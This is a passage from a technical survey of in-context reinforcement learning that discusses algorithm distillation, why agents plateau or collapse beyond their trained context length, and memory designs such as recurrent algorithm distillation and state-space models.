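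The shape of the curve beyond the horizon should depend on where the developers stopped the source algorithm. Laskin and colleagues run it until it converges, so windows from late in training show a stable policy, and the model learns that good performance continues at the same level. If they had stopped at an average return of 12 in a task where 18 is possible, the training data would show steady improvement without a plateau and would contain almost no examples of what follows a window at that level. The model could then stay at 12 or continue the trend. If it reached 15, its windows would hold 60 rewarded transitions, compared with about 48 in the best typical training windows, and each further improvement would make its context less like the training data.

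Published results include models that ended below the source of their training data and models that surpassed it. In Dark Room, AD ended slightly below its source. In Dark Key-to-Door, Ma and colleagues found that AD earned less than DPT. They attribute this to AD's source algorithm, which was far from optimal. DPT was trained with optimal actions as labels, so its data-collection policy did not limit it in the same way. By contrast, *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) reports that a model trained on suboptimal histories can outperform the best policy in its dataset. Those histories came from adding noise to a policy's actions, which avoids training thousands of separate agents.

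That result appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who argue that a model trained to imitate an algorithm cannot beat it. Their argument applies in the limit of unlimited training data, where the model reproduces the algorithm exactly. A model trained on finite data has to generalise, and if it has learned that each episode is a little better than the last, it may continue that improvement beyond the end of its training histories. Artificial noise probably produces a more regular trend than a real algorithm's learning curve, so the result may not carry over to ordinary AD.

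The training histories affect how fast a learner improves as well as the level it finally reaches. When Laskin and colleagues thinned the single-actor histories from 2,000 episodes to 200, AD improved faster than its source, but the last episodes in the thinned histories still came from essentially the same final policy. A learner that levels off much sooner than its source did may therefore still be imitating it faithfully.

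### Training on the model's own histories

AD takes its contexts and its target actions from the same algorithm, which keeps its own histories fairly familiar but ties it to that algorithm's performance. Optimal labels loosen the tie and create the mismatch. Wang and colleagues tried to keep the optimal labels and reduce the mismatch by adding the model's own histories to pretraining:

1. For the first 50 training iterations, sample new tasks, fill the histories with actions from a fixed policy $f$, and label every step with the optimal action.
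2. For the remaining 80 iterations, fill a share $\kappa$ of the histories with actions from $f$ and let the current model generate the rest. Label these with optimal actions too.
3. After each update, use the new model to generate the next batch.

Step 3 is necessary because the model's histories change as it learns. Wang and colleagues plotted 30-step histories from successive versions of a model and found that the histories moved gradually towards those of the Bayes-optimal function. Training a model on data that depend on the model itself can in principle make it oscillate without settling, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

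Their main setting was $\kappa=1/3$, so the model generated two thirds of the later histories. The control used $f$ for all 130 iterations, with all other training settings the same. They compared the two on a linear bandit, the newsvendor problem and a 20-armed bandit, using DPT's architecture for the last. They averaged regret over 128 test runs. On all three problems, the model trained partly on its own histories had clearly lower regret at every iteration after the 50th.

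These runs stayed within the trained length, so untrained positions and extra tokens cannot explain the difference. This makes them the most direct evidence that the contents of a history matter on their own. Their weakness is that each comparison uses one trained model per condition, so the reported spread covers variation between test runs but not between training runs.

They also varied $\kappa$ on a multi-armed bandit. The third column, calculated from the training schedule, counts all 130 iterations.

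| $\kappa$ (share from the fixed policy) | Self-generated, iterations 51–130 | Self-generated, whole of training | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% | similar |
| 0.33 | 67% | 41% | similar |
| 0.66 | 34% | 21% | similar |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | worse |

The decline at 0.9 means that a small share of self-generated histories was not enough. The choice of fixed policy mattered less, because UCB, the paper's own policy and an equal mixture of the two led to similar final performance.

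A bound in the same paper explains part of this pattern. Apart from the training loss and terms for model complexity and sample size, the test loss depends on

$$\kappa\,T\,W(p_f,p_{\hat\theta})+(1-\kappa)\,T\,W(p_{\tilde\theta},p_{\hat\theta}),$$

where $W$ measures the distance between two distributions over histories, $\hat\theta$ is the final model and $\tilde\theta$ the version that generated the data. Successive versions of a model resemble each other, so the second distance should be small, and mixing replaces part of a large distance with a small one. The bound is tightest at $\kappa=0$, yet performance barely changed between 0.1 and 0.66. A moderate share seems to be enough, which helps because generating histories with the model takes longer.

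The self-generated histories were no longer than the others, so the model learns nothing specific about step 101 from them. The newsvendor test at twice the training horizon combined this training with a sliding window, so its success cannot be credited to either alone.

Transferring the method to AD raises a practical problem with the labels. For a history the model generated, the label would have to be the source algorithm's next action. UCB computes its choice from the pulls and rewards so far, so it can supply this label easily. A3C stores what it has learned in its weights, so developers would have to train a copy on the model's history to get its next action.

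### When old evidence outweighs new

A long history can also mislead an agent when the task has changed. Run and Ding's (2026) survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, uses the term "context inertia" for cases in which a long context outweighs new evidence, so the agent sees the new rewards but changes its behaviour late. The survey distinguishes this from "stale imitation", in which the model copies old trajectories that earned high returns before the rewards or the dynamics changed.

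A simple bandit shows how inertia grows with the length of the history. Arm A has paid 0.8 on average for $n$ pulls and then drops to 0.3. Arm B is known to pay 0.5. A learner that compares plain averages leaves A once

$$\frac{0.8\,n+0.3\,m}{n+m}<0.5,$$

which happens after $m=1.5\,n$ further pulls. With 20 old pulls in the history, the delay is 30 pulls. With 200 it is 300 pulls, at a cost of 60 in reward. If the same learner used a window of the last 50 pulls, it would switch after about 30 pulls and lose only 6. In a fixed bandit a short window costs reward because it discards valid evidence, while here it saves reward because the evidence has expired.

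Run and Ding propose a test that holds the evidence from after the change constant and varies the amount from before it. An agent with inertia will respond later when there is more old evidence. To test for stale imitation, they suggest inserting demonstrations that were optimal before the change. They also argue that training on fixed tasks may teach a model to keep relying on old successes, and that the remedy is to train on contexts in which once-useful evidence becomes wrong. A dataset with many tasks does not provide such contexts if each context contains only one task.

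The goal in Dark Room stays fixed for the whole run, so outdated facts about the task cannot cause a fall in return there. Old behaviour can still mislead an AD agent, because the model infers from its context how far learning has progressed. Suppose the agent fails for six episodes and then succeeds for four. A window of the last four episodes contains 72 rewarded transitions out of 80, or 90%. A window of all ten contains 72 out of 200, or 36%, which looks more like a mediocre policy. If the model estimates progress from the overall share of rewards and gives too little weight to the latest episodes, it will act worse with the longer window, even though that window contains everything the shorter one does. Run and Ding's test for inertia could be adapted to detect this in a fixed task by keeping the four successful episodes and varying the number of failures before them.

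## Plateaus and collapses measured in later episodes

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports one of the clearest published collapses. It compares two copies of an agent in SafeDarkRoom, where the agent cannot see the goal or the hazards and stepping on a hazard adds to its cost. Both copies ran with a window of 1,500 steps, but one had trained on sequences of only 300 steps, or about 10 episodes.

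| | Trained on 300 steps | Trained on 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Return at episode 10 | 0.834 | 0.751 |
| Cost at episode 10 | 1.148 | 2.384 |
| Return at episode 50 | 0.532 | 0.980 |
| Cost at episode 50 | 4.664 | 0.617 |

After 10 episodes, the copy trained on 300 steps had the higher return and less than half the other copy's cost, so a developer who stopped the evaluation there would pick it. By episode 50, its return was little more than half the other copy's, and its cost was over seven times as high.

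Short evaluations may systematically favour short training sequences. The reward part of this agent's training objective includes rewards from later episodes, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for 37% of its value. In a 1,500-step sequence, early exploration can increase reward over dozens of later episodes, whereas in a 300-step sequence any benefit has to come within ten. The copy trained on longer sequences therefore probably learned to accept more hazards at the start.

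The agent's base policy, SCARED, comes from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and learns by online reinforcement learning under a cost budget, not by AD. Its transformer follows the AMAGO design of Grigsby and colleagues, with one token per step. A "shield" then lowers the probability of actions whose predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. The policy and the cost predictions share an encoder, so if long inputs distort its output, the agent both chooses worse actions and loses its protection against costly ones. That would fit the fourfold rise in cost between episodes 10 and 50.

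The hyperparameters listed for the agent include four layers and eight attention heads but don't specify the positional encoding, so the cause of the collapse is unclear. If the agent used a learned position table, the likely cause would be its untrained entries from step 301 on. If it used a relative encoding or none, diluted attention and unfamiliar histories become more likely. The reported errors also cover only variation between test runs. Zhou and colleagues found that models with equal accuracy at trained lengths varied widely at longer ones, so a second pair of training runs could produce a larger or smaller gap.

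### A collapse without longer inputs

The same paper ran two simulated robots, Point and Car, for 100 episodes of up to 75 steps. Both had trained on sequences of 1,500 steps, about 20 episodes, and kept a rolling window of 1,500 steps at test time. Point's return fell from 0.642 at episode 20 to 0.339 at episode 100, while its cost rose from 1.736 to 11.546. Car's return fell from 0.911 at episode 20 to 0.039 at episode 50 and had barely changed by episode 100.

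The input never exceeded the trained length, so extra tokens cannot have diluted attention. If the program numbers transitions by their place in the window, untrained positions cannot be the cause either. If it numbers them by time since the start of the run, every position after step 1,500 is untrained.

One possible explanation is that the agents' training never included a window that starts in the middle of a run. SCARED's pretraining switches to a new environment after a fixed number of episodes (15 for Point and Car in the main comparisons). If the agents in this test trained the same way, no training task lasted longer than 1,125 steps, so a 1,500-step window could always hold the whole task, including the first exploration. In testing, the early exploration first drops out of the window after about 20 episodes. AD trains on random cuts, so its training constantly includes such windows,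 and Laskin and colleagues' agents stayed near their best return for 1,000 episodes. Training Point and Car agents on random cuts of longer runs would test this explanation.

The two robots also failed differently. At episode 50, Car earned almost nothing and its cost was only 0.203, which would fit an agent that hardly moves. Point kept about half its return and hit far more hazards.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) report a better result for AD in a similar task. They trained models on 100-step sequences from a 13-by-13 Dark Room with 50 hidden obstacles, then ran them for 50 episodes of up to 30 steps. A 100-step sequence covers little more than three full-length episodes, yet return rose and cost fell over the run. The training histories also lasted 50 episodes, so the test did not run for more episodes than those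 histories.

Their results for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, were less stable. The training sequences covered two episodes of 200 steps, and the test lasted ten episodes. The share of episodes that exceeded the cost budget fell in the second episode, then rose again. Forgetting could explain the rise. As in a bandit, an agent that behaves well stops gathering the information it relies on. An agent that stays below the speed limit gets no new evidence of where the limit is, and its old evidence soon leaves the context window.

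The late rise in violations is weak evidence of forgetting, given another comparison in the same study. Kwon and colleagues also trained a version of safe AD with an adjustable penalty on costly actions. It exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes, compared with 36% for ordinary safe AD, and the rate did not climb. With the penalty switched off, the rate was still only 21%. The added component is designed not to affect the training of the policy, so most of the difference between the two versions probably comes from chance variation between training runs, of which there were only three per version.

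### Delayed-Bandit

Ma and colleagues designed a bandit task, Delayed-Bandit, in which useful evidence lies far back in the history. Each run has three parts:

1. The agent makes 50 ordinary pulls.
2. A series of distractor steps follows, with random actions and zero reward. A separate observation token marks them as distractions.
3. The agent makes 50 more pulls on the same bandit.

The source algorithm is a version of UCB that picks the arm with the highest $\hat\mu_a+1/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_a$ is the number of times it has been pulled. UCB ignores the distractors, so after the delay its choices still use everything it learned earlier. The training loss also counts only the genuine pulls.

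Ma and colleagues trained every model on 1,000 tasks with a delay of 50 steps and tested it on 100 new tasks with delays of 0, 50, 100 and 200. They compared two AD models, one with a window of 50 transitions and one with a window of 300, and a recurrent model that compresses old history. They averaged the results over five training seeds and five evaluation seeds. The recurrent model's regret stayed close to UCB's even at the two longest delays.

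Without a delay, both AD models performed about as well as UCB. With a delay of 50 or more, the short-window model sees only distractors when the agent resumes pulling, so it has to explore again. Forgetting alone explains this, because the window is the same length as in training and windows full of distractors were common in training. Delays beyond 50 should not affect this model any further, because its window looks the same after 50 distractors as after 200.

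The model's second round of exploration is probably less efficient than its first. In the training data, the pulls after the delay come from a UCB learner that still has its old statistics, so they already favour good arms. The model therefore gets few examples of starting over after the distractors end.

The long-window model retained the first 50 pulls and did well at the trained delay, but its regret rose substantially at delays of 100 and 200. It uses learned absolute positions and three tokens per transition, and its training sequences were 450 tokens long, or 150 transitions.

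| Delay | Total transitions | Positions of the decisions after the delay | Decisions at untrained positions | Genuine pulls in the history when pulling resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 151–298 | none | 100% |
| 50 | 150 | 301–448 | none | 50% |
| 100 | 200 | 451–598 | all 50 | 33% |
| 200 | 300 | 751–898 | all 50 | 20% |

At a delay of 100, the first decision after the distractors falls on position 451, just past the end of the training sequences. The long-window model therefore performs as would be expected if untrained table entries were the cause.

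The result at zero delay also fits this account. The model performed well on decisions at positions 151 to 298, although these positions always held distractors in training and the model had never chosen an action there. The vectors for those positions had still been trained as part of the context.

Dilution is a less likely cause, because the distractors are easy to recognise. If attention scores for genuine pulls exceed those for distractors by 5, the 50 early pulls together receive 99% of the weight after a delay of 50 and 97% after a delay of 200.

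The remaining confound is the run of distractors itself. A model trained on runs of exactly 50 zero-reward steps has never seen 100 or 200 in a row, so the contents of the history become unfamiliar at the same delays at which the positions do. Two further tests could separate these explanations:

- Use a delay of 60. Only the last ten pulls then fall on untrained positions. Untrained entries would raise the regret over those ten pulls, while a problem with the longer distractor run should appear as soon as pulling resumes.
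- Use 20 pulls, 100 distractors and 30 pulls. The total is still 150 transitions, so every position is a trained one, but the distractor run is twice as long as in training.

In the training curves at a delay of 50, an early measurement also favours the wrong model. Before training, regret over the 100 genuine pulls was about 33, the expected loss from choosing randomly among five arms with uniformly distributed payouts, where the best arm averages 5/6 and a random one 1/2. The short-window model improved faster and was still ahead after 20,000 updates, but then levelled off. The long-window model overtook it after 25,000 to 30,000 updates and reached a regret of 6.9.

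Language-model agents can also lose their history and start over. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent for computer terminals, describes a period when 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed because length settings did not match. The agent kept only a short fragment of its past and repeated finished work, and its average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. It still earned rewards, so a reward curve alone could have missed the fault. A reward curve could also miss the fault in an AD agent that explores again after every long interruption but recovers within a few pulls.

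### Runs past the trained length that kept improving

An agent can run well past its training context length without its performance collapsing. *ReLIC* trains an agent by reinforcement learning to find small objects in unfamiliar houses, using only camera images and its own movements. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the agent keeps its history from one search to the next in the same house. The agent trained on contexts of about 4,000 steps and then ran for 32,000 steps, or 80 episodes. Its success rate stayed above 50% after episode 20 and exceeded 55% by the end.

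Most of the improvement came early. Episodes averaged 400 steps, so episode 20 ended at about 8,000 steps, twice the training length. From there to eight times the training length, the success rate rose by only a few percentage points, but the fourfold growth in the history did not harm performance.

The agent's positional encoding probably helped. A learned table marks the step within each episode, and a rotary encoding marks the episode number. No episode exceeds 500 steps, so the step numbers stay within the trained range however many episodes follow, and only the episode numbers become unfamiliar. The developers also shuffled older episodes during training, which discourages the agent from relying on their order. In a smaller set of houses, training without shuffling lowered the final success rate by three percentage points.

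The same agent design maintained its performance in simpler tasks. In the 10-by-10 Dark Room, where the test run was about eight times as long as the training context, return reached 89 after 10 episodes. An agent that walked straight from the corner to a randomly placed goal would average about 92. DPT reached 75 after 39 episodes in Lee and colleagues' results, though it is uncertain what its context window contained in that test. In Miniworld, DPT's return oscillated from episode to episode, while the ReLIC agent's remained stable.

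A flat curve past the training length is sometimes unrelated to length. *ReLIC* compares its agent with RL², which uses a recurrent network, and with Transformer-XL, the architecture behind DeepMind's adaptive agent AdA. Both baselines trained on 4,000 steps and ran for 8,000. Transformer-XL's success rate stayed near 10%, and RL²'s started there and declined. Neither learned in context even in the early episodes, so their later results are weak evidence about length extrapolation. After 157 million training steps, the ReLIC agent did not improve across episodes either, but with more training it did. A plateau from the first episode onwards can therefore mean that training ended too soon.

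Recurrent networks often tolerate runs longer than their training sequences. According to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), developers usually train on short fixed-length sequences but let the network carry its internal state through the whole episode at test time. The paper cites earlier work to argue that this mismatch does not usually do much harm. RL²'s decline is an exception, and carrying state across many episodes is a harder test than carrying it through one.

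Some evaluations run long enough to reveal a collapse, but their definition of success doesn't rule one out. *XLand-100B* (2024) provides training histories for a large family of grid worlds and evaluates AD for 500 episodes from an empty context. It considers a model to be learning in context if the mean return "rises up until some level". A model that levels off at half the optimum meets this criterion, and so does one that rises and later falls, unless someone also checks the end of the curve.

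For language models, the number of episodes in each training run can matter even when the text fits into the context. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. One was rewarded for successes over three consecutive episodes of a game, while the other was trained on one episode at a time. The researchers tested both versions for three episodes on games that neither had played in training.

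| Success rate in episode 3 | No extra training | Trained on single episodes | Trained across three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The model trained on single episodes had no training on a second or third episode. Its success rate levelled off or fell over the three episodes, and in Mastermind it ended below that of the untrained model. The base model handles contexts of 32,768 tokens, so untrained positions are an unlikely cause. Single-episode training never rewarded the model for using earlier attempts, which is enough to explain why it did not use them. The model trained across episodes kept improving, but only over the three episodes it had trained for.

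### Step count and context length in language-model agents

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the number of steps causes the decline of language-model agents on long tasks, and that the length of the context does not. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four task families, the agent has to apply a series of operations, such as updates to account balances, and report the result. Mittal gave the same operations to the models in three ways:

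- In the natural condition, one operation arrives per turn and the whole history stays in the context.
- In the compressed condition, the turns are the same, but the agent gets a carried-over state and only a window of recent history.
- In the padded condition, all the operations arrive in a single turn.

Success fell in all three conditions as the number of operations grew from 2 to 32. Each doubling lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 in the natural condition, 0.69 in the compressed one and 0.40 in the padded one. Shortening the contexts made the decline steeper, which suggests that long contexts were not the problem.

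This is good evidence against indiscriminate truncation, but weaker evidence that context length is not a cause. The compressed condition removes information along with tokens, as a sliding window does, so the loss of information could outweigh any benefit from a shorter input. No condition adds irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations fixed. Delayed-Bandit comes closer to that test because it always has 100 genuine pulls. The long-window AD model did worse on it as the history grew. The extra steps required no correct decisions, so step count in Mittal's sense cannot explain this decline.

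The proposed law is that an agent with a success probability of $r$ per step completes $H$ dependent steps with probability $r^H$. In Dark Room, this describes success within an episode but predicts no decline across episodes. Because the environment resets, an agent that needs eight correct moves and makes each with probability 0.99 succeeds 92% of the time in both episode 1 and episode 100. Success can decline across episodes only if $r$ falls, and the law does not explain why it would. Running for many episodes did not by itself cause collapse in SafeDarkRoom either, since both agents ran for 50 episodes and only one collapsed.

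Mittal reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This does not establish that the model's decisions got worse, because in a task with running balances, one early mistake makes later balances wrong even if the model carries out every later operation correctly. Errors in the history could also have made further errors more likely, as they might for an AD agent.

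The fourth task family is closer to an agent's normal work. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and has to inspect each one to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time on chains of 2 and 4 steps, 67% of the time on 8 steps and 27% on 16. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 100% at 2 steps to 0% at 8. These are older models, so the exact lengths at which they fail are a poor guide to where current models fail.

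The study reports an average $r$ of 0.61 and a projected success rate of 0.42 for eight-step tasks, but $0.61^8$ is about 0.02. Averaging over tasks of very different difficulty could explain the higher figure, but then a single value of $r$ would not describe the data.

### Tests that separate the causes

The experiments so far mostly compare whole agents or whole runs, so several possible causes vary at once. A more informative method would be to copy a run at a chosen episode, change one thing in the copy's context, and let both versions continue. Four such changes would distinguish between most of the explanations.

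Clearing the context resets the agent to its starting condition, and because the weights are fixed, its return must go back to the first-episode level. If it does not, the program is carrying something over outside the context, such as a stale cache or a step counter. After the reset, a decline caused by input length should recur at the same length each time, whereas one caused by a loop of failures that began with bad luck should recur at different times or not at all.

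Shrinking the window to the training context length removes untrained positions and extra tokens at the same time. If the agent has a learned position table, the program also has to renumber the remaining transitions from 1.

Shifting the position indices isolates the effect of position. In the simplest version, the tokens of a healthy run with a short history are numbered from, say, 451 instead of 1, without changing their contents or how many there are. A uniform shift does not affect relative encodings, so testing those requires widening the gaps between tokens. The test does not apply to the original DPT, which has no positional encoding.

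The fourth change replaces the agent's own history with one that the source algorithm produced on the same task. The replacement must have the same length and about the same number of useful transitions, such as visits to the goal. Otherwise it may help only because it contains information that the agent's own history lacked.

| Change | Truncation | Untrained positions | Diluted attention | Unfamiliar histories |
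|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the context | Return starts over, then falls again once useful transitions leave the window | Return starts over, then falls again at the same input length | The same, but the second fall is gradual | Return starts over, and the timing of any second fall varies between runs |
| Shrink the window to the training length | No gain, and a loss if useful transitions disappear | Return recovers | Return recovers | Little change if recent episodes are just as unfamiliar |
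| Move a short history to untrained indices | No change | Return falls | No change | No change |
| Substitute a matched source history | Return stays low | Return stays low | Return stays low | Return recovers |

The table has no separate test for dilution, which is the likely cause if a smaller window helps and shifted indices do no harm. Nakanishi's length-dependent scaling of the attention scores would test for it directly.

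If untrained positions make an agent miss the goal for several episodes, its recent history fills up with failures. Shrinking the window at that point restores familiar positions but leaves the failures in context, so return may stay low even though length caused the original decline. Developers should therefore also shrink the window shortly before the decline begins, which means around episode 10 for the SafeDarkRoom agent trained on 300 steps.

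Evaluations also need to control for the task itself, because the best possible performance can depend on how much history is available. For this reason, *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026), a study of transformers that carry out a standard learning rule in context, tests each model at its own training length and at a common length of 20 transitions. The learning rules that the models imitate also performed differently at different lengths, and longer windows did not always help. In Delayed-Bandit, UCB can serve as the control because the distractors do not affect it.

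The SafeDarkRoom agents have no source algorithm, but one copy could be tested on the other's history. At episode 50, the copy trained on 300 steps would receive the other copy's full, successful history on the same layout. If its return recovered, the contents of its own history would have caused the low return. If its return stayed low even though the new history clearly recorded the goal and the hazards, the cause would have to be the length of the input or the positions of its tokens. A 300-step window with shifted position indices would then distinguish between these two causes.

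## Designs that extend the usable history

A sliding window forgets old transitions, and a longer window takes the model outside its trained lengths. Most designs that try to avoid both problems keep the input short and store the older history in another form. (Randomised positions and self-generated training data change how a model trains, not what it remembers.)

| Design | What enters memory | How memory changes | Failure it addresses | New risk |
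|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed memory | Blocks of transitions, reduced to a few learned vectors | A gate blends each new summary into the old one | Forgetting, untrained positions, diluted attention | Lost detail, unstable training |
| Recurrent state | Every transition | A fixed-size state updates at every step | The same, plus rising cost per step | States unlike any in training |
| External store | Every finished episode | The store grows, and a search picks a few excerpts | Forgetting, diluted attention | The search misses what matters |
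| Selective eviction | Transitions, sometimes only from good episodes | A rule removes the least useful ones | Loss of rare evidence | A context unlike any real history |
| Longer training context | The whole history | New transitions join the end | All length-related failures, up to the new limit | Cost, slower learning |

### Recurrent Algorithm Distillation

The recurrent model from the Delayed-Bandit experiment is Ma and colleagues' compressed-memory design, Recurrent Algorithm Distillation (RAD). Its working memory holds up to $K$ recent transitions in full, and its long-term memory holds $L$ latent tokens, vectors that summarise all older transitions. In the 9 by 9 Dark Room, $K$ is 25 and $L$ is 15. Each transition takes three tokens, so the input never exceeds 90 tokens, compared with 240 for AD.

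A run goes like this:

1. The agent starts with both memories empty and acts as an AD agent would, adding each transition to the working memory.
2. When the working memory is full, a second transformer, the compressor, reads it together with the long-term memory $z$. A set of learned query tokens attends to this material and turns into $L$ new latent tokens, the candidate summary $c$.
3. The first candidate simply becomes $z$. After that, a gate blends each candidate into the existing memory.
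4. The agent keeps only the last $p$ transitions in its working memory (5 in Dark Room) and continues, choosing each action from $z$, the working memory and the current observation.

The gated update is

$$g=\sigma(W_g[z,c]+b_g),\qquad \delta=\tanh(W_\delta[z,c]+b_\delta),\qquad z\leftarrow(1-g)\odot z+g\odot(c+\delta),$$

where $\sigma$ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\delta$ is a learned correction between −1 and 1. If an entry of $g$ is near 0, the old value survives. If it is near 1, the candidate replaces it.

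Keeping old content for long requires either a nearly closed gate or a compressor that copies that content into the candidate. In Dark Room, RAD compresses once per 20-step episode. For the gate alone to preserve half of a value over 49 compressions, $g$ could average at most about 1.4%. Ma and colleagues tried three simpler updates: replacing $z$ with $c$, adding the two and normalising, and scaling $c$ by a gate computed from $z$. The full gate gave the highest median return in Dark Room and the least variation.

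Training has two phases. First, the compressor learns to produce latent tokens from which another network can reconstruct the original transitions. Then all parts train together on AD's usual task of predicting the source algorithm's actions. For $n$ compressions, a training sequence covers

$$\ell=K+n(K-p)$$

transitions. The model compresses $n$ times and predicts the actions in the last working memory. A 1,000-transition history in Dark Room has room for 48 compressions. Training starts with at most one and lifts the limit for the last quarter of the updates, when a quarter of the batches involve nine or more. The model therefore trains on memories that it has itself rewritten many times.

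In Dark Room, the training signal reaches back through only the latest five compressions, so it cannot directly train the compressor to save information for use ten episodes later. It can train the compressor to preserve information over five compressions, and what the compressor learns may also work over longer spans. The published loss also has a small leak, because the model has to predict the actions in the $p$ transitions that stay in the working memory, even though these have already passed through the compressor. This affects 5 of the 25 predictions in Dark Room and may cause the latent tokens to use capacity for recent actions.

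### What RAD achieved and what it cost

In Delayed-Bandit, RAD was trained with 50 distractor steps and matched UCB when tested with 100 and 200. Its input stayed within trained positions and its token count did not grow. Only the number of compressions exceeded training, rising from three in a 150-transition history to six in a 300-transition run.

The settings made this test easier than it might have been. RAD's working memory holds exactly 50 transitions in this test, so the first compression comes right after the 50 opening pulls and before any distractor. Every later compression before pulling resumes covers at most five real pulls. Distractors also have their own observation token, so the gate only has to learn to leave the memory unchanged when that token appears. A harder test would scatter the useful pulls among the distractors.

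In Dark Room, RAD earned a higher return than AD, and its return kept rising after episode 50, where the training histories end. This result comes from a comparison of four versions of the compressor, all of which improved with more interaction. The plain autoencoder that RAD uses ended with the highest return, and its lead became clearer after episode 50. A version that stored summaries as entries from a fixed codebook learned faster at first but fluctuated more. RAD's return could have kept rising after episode 50 because it learns more slowly than its source and was still catching up.

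In Dark Key-to-Door, RAD again earned more reward than AD but less than DPT, which trained on optimal actions. Memory may not explain all of RAD's lead over AD, because the listed batch sizes imply that RAD's policy trained on four times as many sequences in this environment. In Dark Room, the two policies trained on the same number of sequences, not counting RAD's compressor pretraining.

Ma and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations per action. Meta-World in the table is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

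| Environment | Largest input, AD and RAD (tokens) | Operations per action, AD and RAD (millions) | RAD relative to AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed-Bandit, short-window AD | 150 and 165 | 59.8 and 43.0 | 0.72 |
| Delayed-Bandit, long-window AD | 900 and 165 | 263.4 and 43.0 | 0.16 |
| Dark Room | 240 and 90 | 144.8 and 27.8 | 0.19 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 and 216 | 203.4 and 85.9 | 0.42 |
| Meta-World | 1,200 and 300 | 1,840 and 130.6 | 0.07 |

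RAD uses less computation than even the short-window AD model, although RAD's largest input is slightly larger, because RAD's working memory shrinks after every compression and is only about half full on average. The saving is weaker in Dark Key-to-Door, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards and the difficulty of preserving useful information. A Dark Key-to-Door episode contains at most two rewards, so the memory has to keep a few isolated events, whereas a good Dark Room episode repeats the goal's location on most steps. The Dark Key-to-Door model has four times the long-term memory of the Dark Room model (60 latent tokens) and more than twice the working memory (52 recent transitions).

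RAD was also the slowest to train. On Delayed-Bandit, it reached its best performance only after about 60,000 training updates, on top of 20,000 for pretraining. Ma and colleagues name unstable training as a key limitation, since the training signal has to pass through another stage for every memory update.

### State-space models

A recurrent model has no separate working memory and compresses its history at every step. In a state-space model, a modern type of recurrent model, the state $h_t$ and the output $y_t$ are

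$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current input. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives. The state never grows, so a step costs the same after a million transitions as after ten. In its pure form, the model has no position vectors to run out of and no softmax to dilute.

Compressing the history can make better use of a fixed amount of memory than keeping only a window of recent tokens. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) compared language models that use windowed attention with models that use linear attention, which adds each token to a fixed-size state. At equal state size, linear attention did better at every context length and compute budget. A model with a 32-token window gained nothing from text more than 100 tokens back, while linear attention kept improving throughout the 1,024 tokens tested.

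*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest test of agents beyond their trained length. The agents had to balance a pole on a cart without seeing velocities, and a random matrix scrambled the observations and actions of each task. They had 16 attempts per task in training and 32 in testing. An agent with S5, a state-space model, kept performing well after attempt 16, while an agent with a GRU, an older recurrent network, appeared to have overfitted to the training horizon. Each result averages four training seeds, but the test covers a single family of tasks at only twice the trained length.

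Lu and colleagues also had to keep the state from carrying over between tasks during training, because a training sequence can contain the end of one task and the start of another. Ordinary recurrent networks clear the state when they reach the boundary, but S5 computes all its states in parallel. They therefore attached a reset flag to every step. When the program combines two stretches of history and the later one contains a reset, it discards the earlier one's contribution. The result doesn't depend on how the program groups the steps, so training remains parallel, and the S5 agent ran about twice as fast as the GRU agent.

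Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced AD's transformer with Mamba, a state-space model whose matrices depend on the input. They compared models of similar size on four simulated robot tasks, using the best context length for each. Mamba's final performance was better on all four tasks, but only narrowly on two.

Beaussant and Mounsif also varied the context from a few episodes to the entire training history, which they had thinned by keeping one episode in 4, 8 or 10. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, where a two-legged robot has to discover a hidden target speed, only the model with the whole history learned. Models with shorter contexts made an initial guess and then stopped improving. On the simplest task, reaching for a hidden point, models with shorter contexts learned faster. Beaussant and Mounsif report no separate test beyond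 the trained length, so their results show that Mamba can use long histories but don't show whether it extrapolates.

Replacing the transformer with Mamba does not always improve results. *Decision Mamba* (2024) made the same replacement on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot-control data, and got an average score of 76.97 with Mamba and 82.84 with the transformer, where 100 is expert level. The two comparisons may disagree because each D4RL dataset covers one fixed task, so the benchmark depends less on identifying a new task from a long history.

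*Decision Mamba* therefore combines the two. Every $c$ steps, a Mamba module reads a thinned history of several episodes, with one state and the total reward for each block of $c$ steps. It outputs a sub-goal vector, and a transformer chooses the next $c$ actions from that vector and the latest few transitions. The transformer could learn to ignore the sub-goal, so training also supplies sub-goals taken from later, high-reward states in the same recording. Removing these sub-goals lowered returns in the grid worlds. The hybrid scored 87.53 on D4RL and ran 28 times faster than transformer baselines on long tasks. Its memory test had up to 20,000 steps but used contexts as long as the task, so it does not test extrapolation either.

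### Recurrent states at untrained lengths

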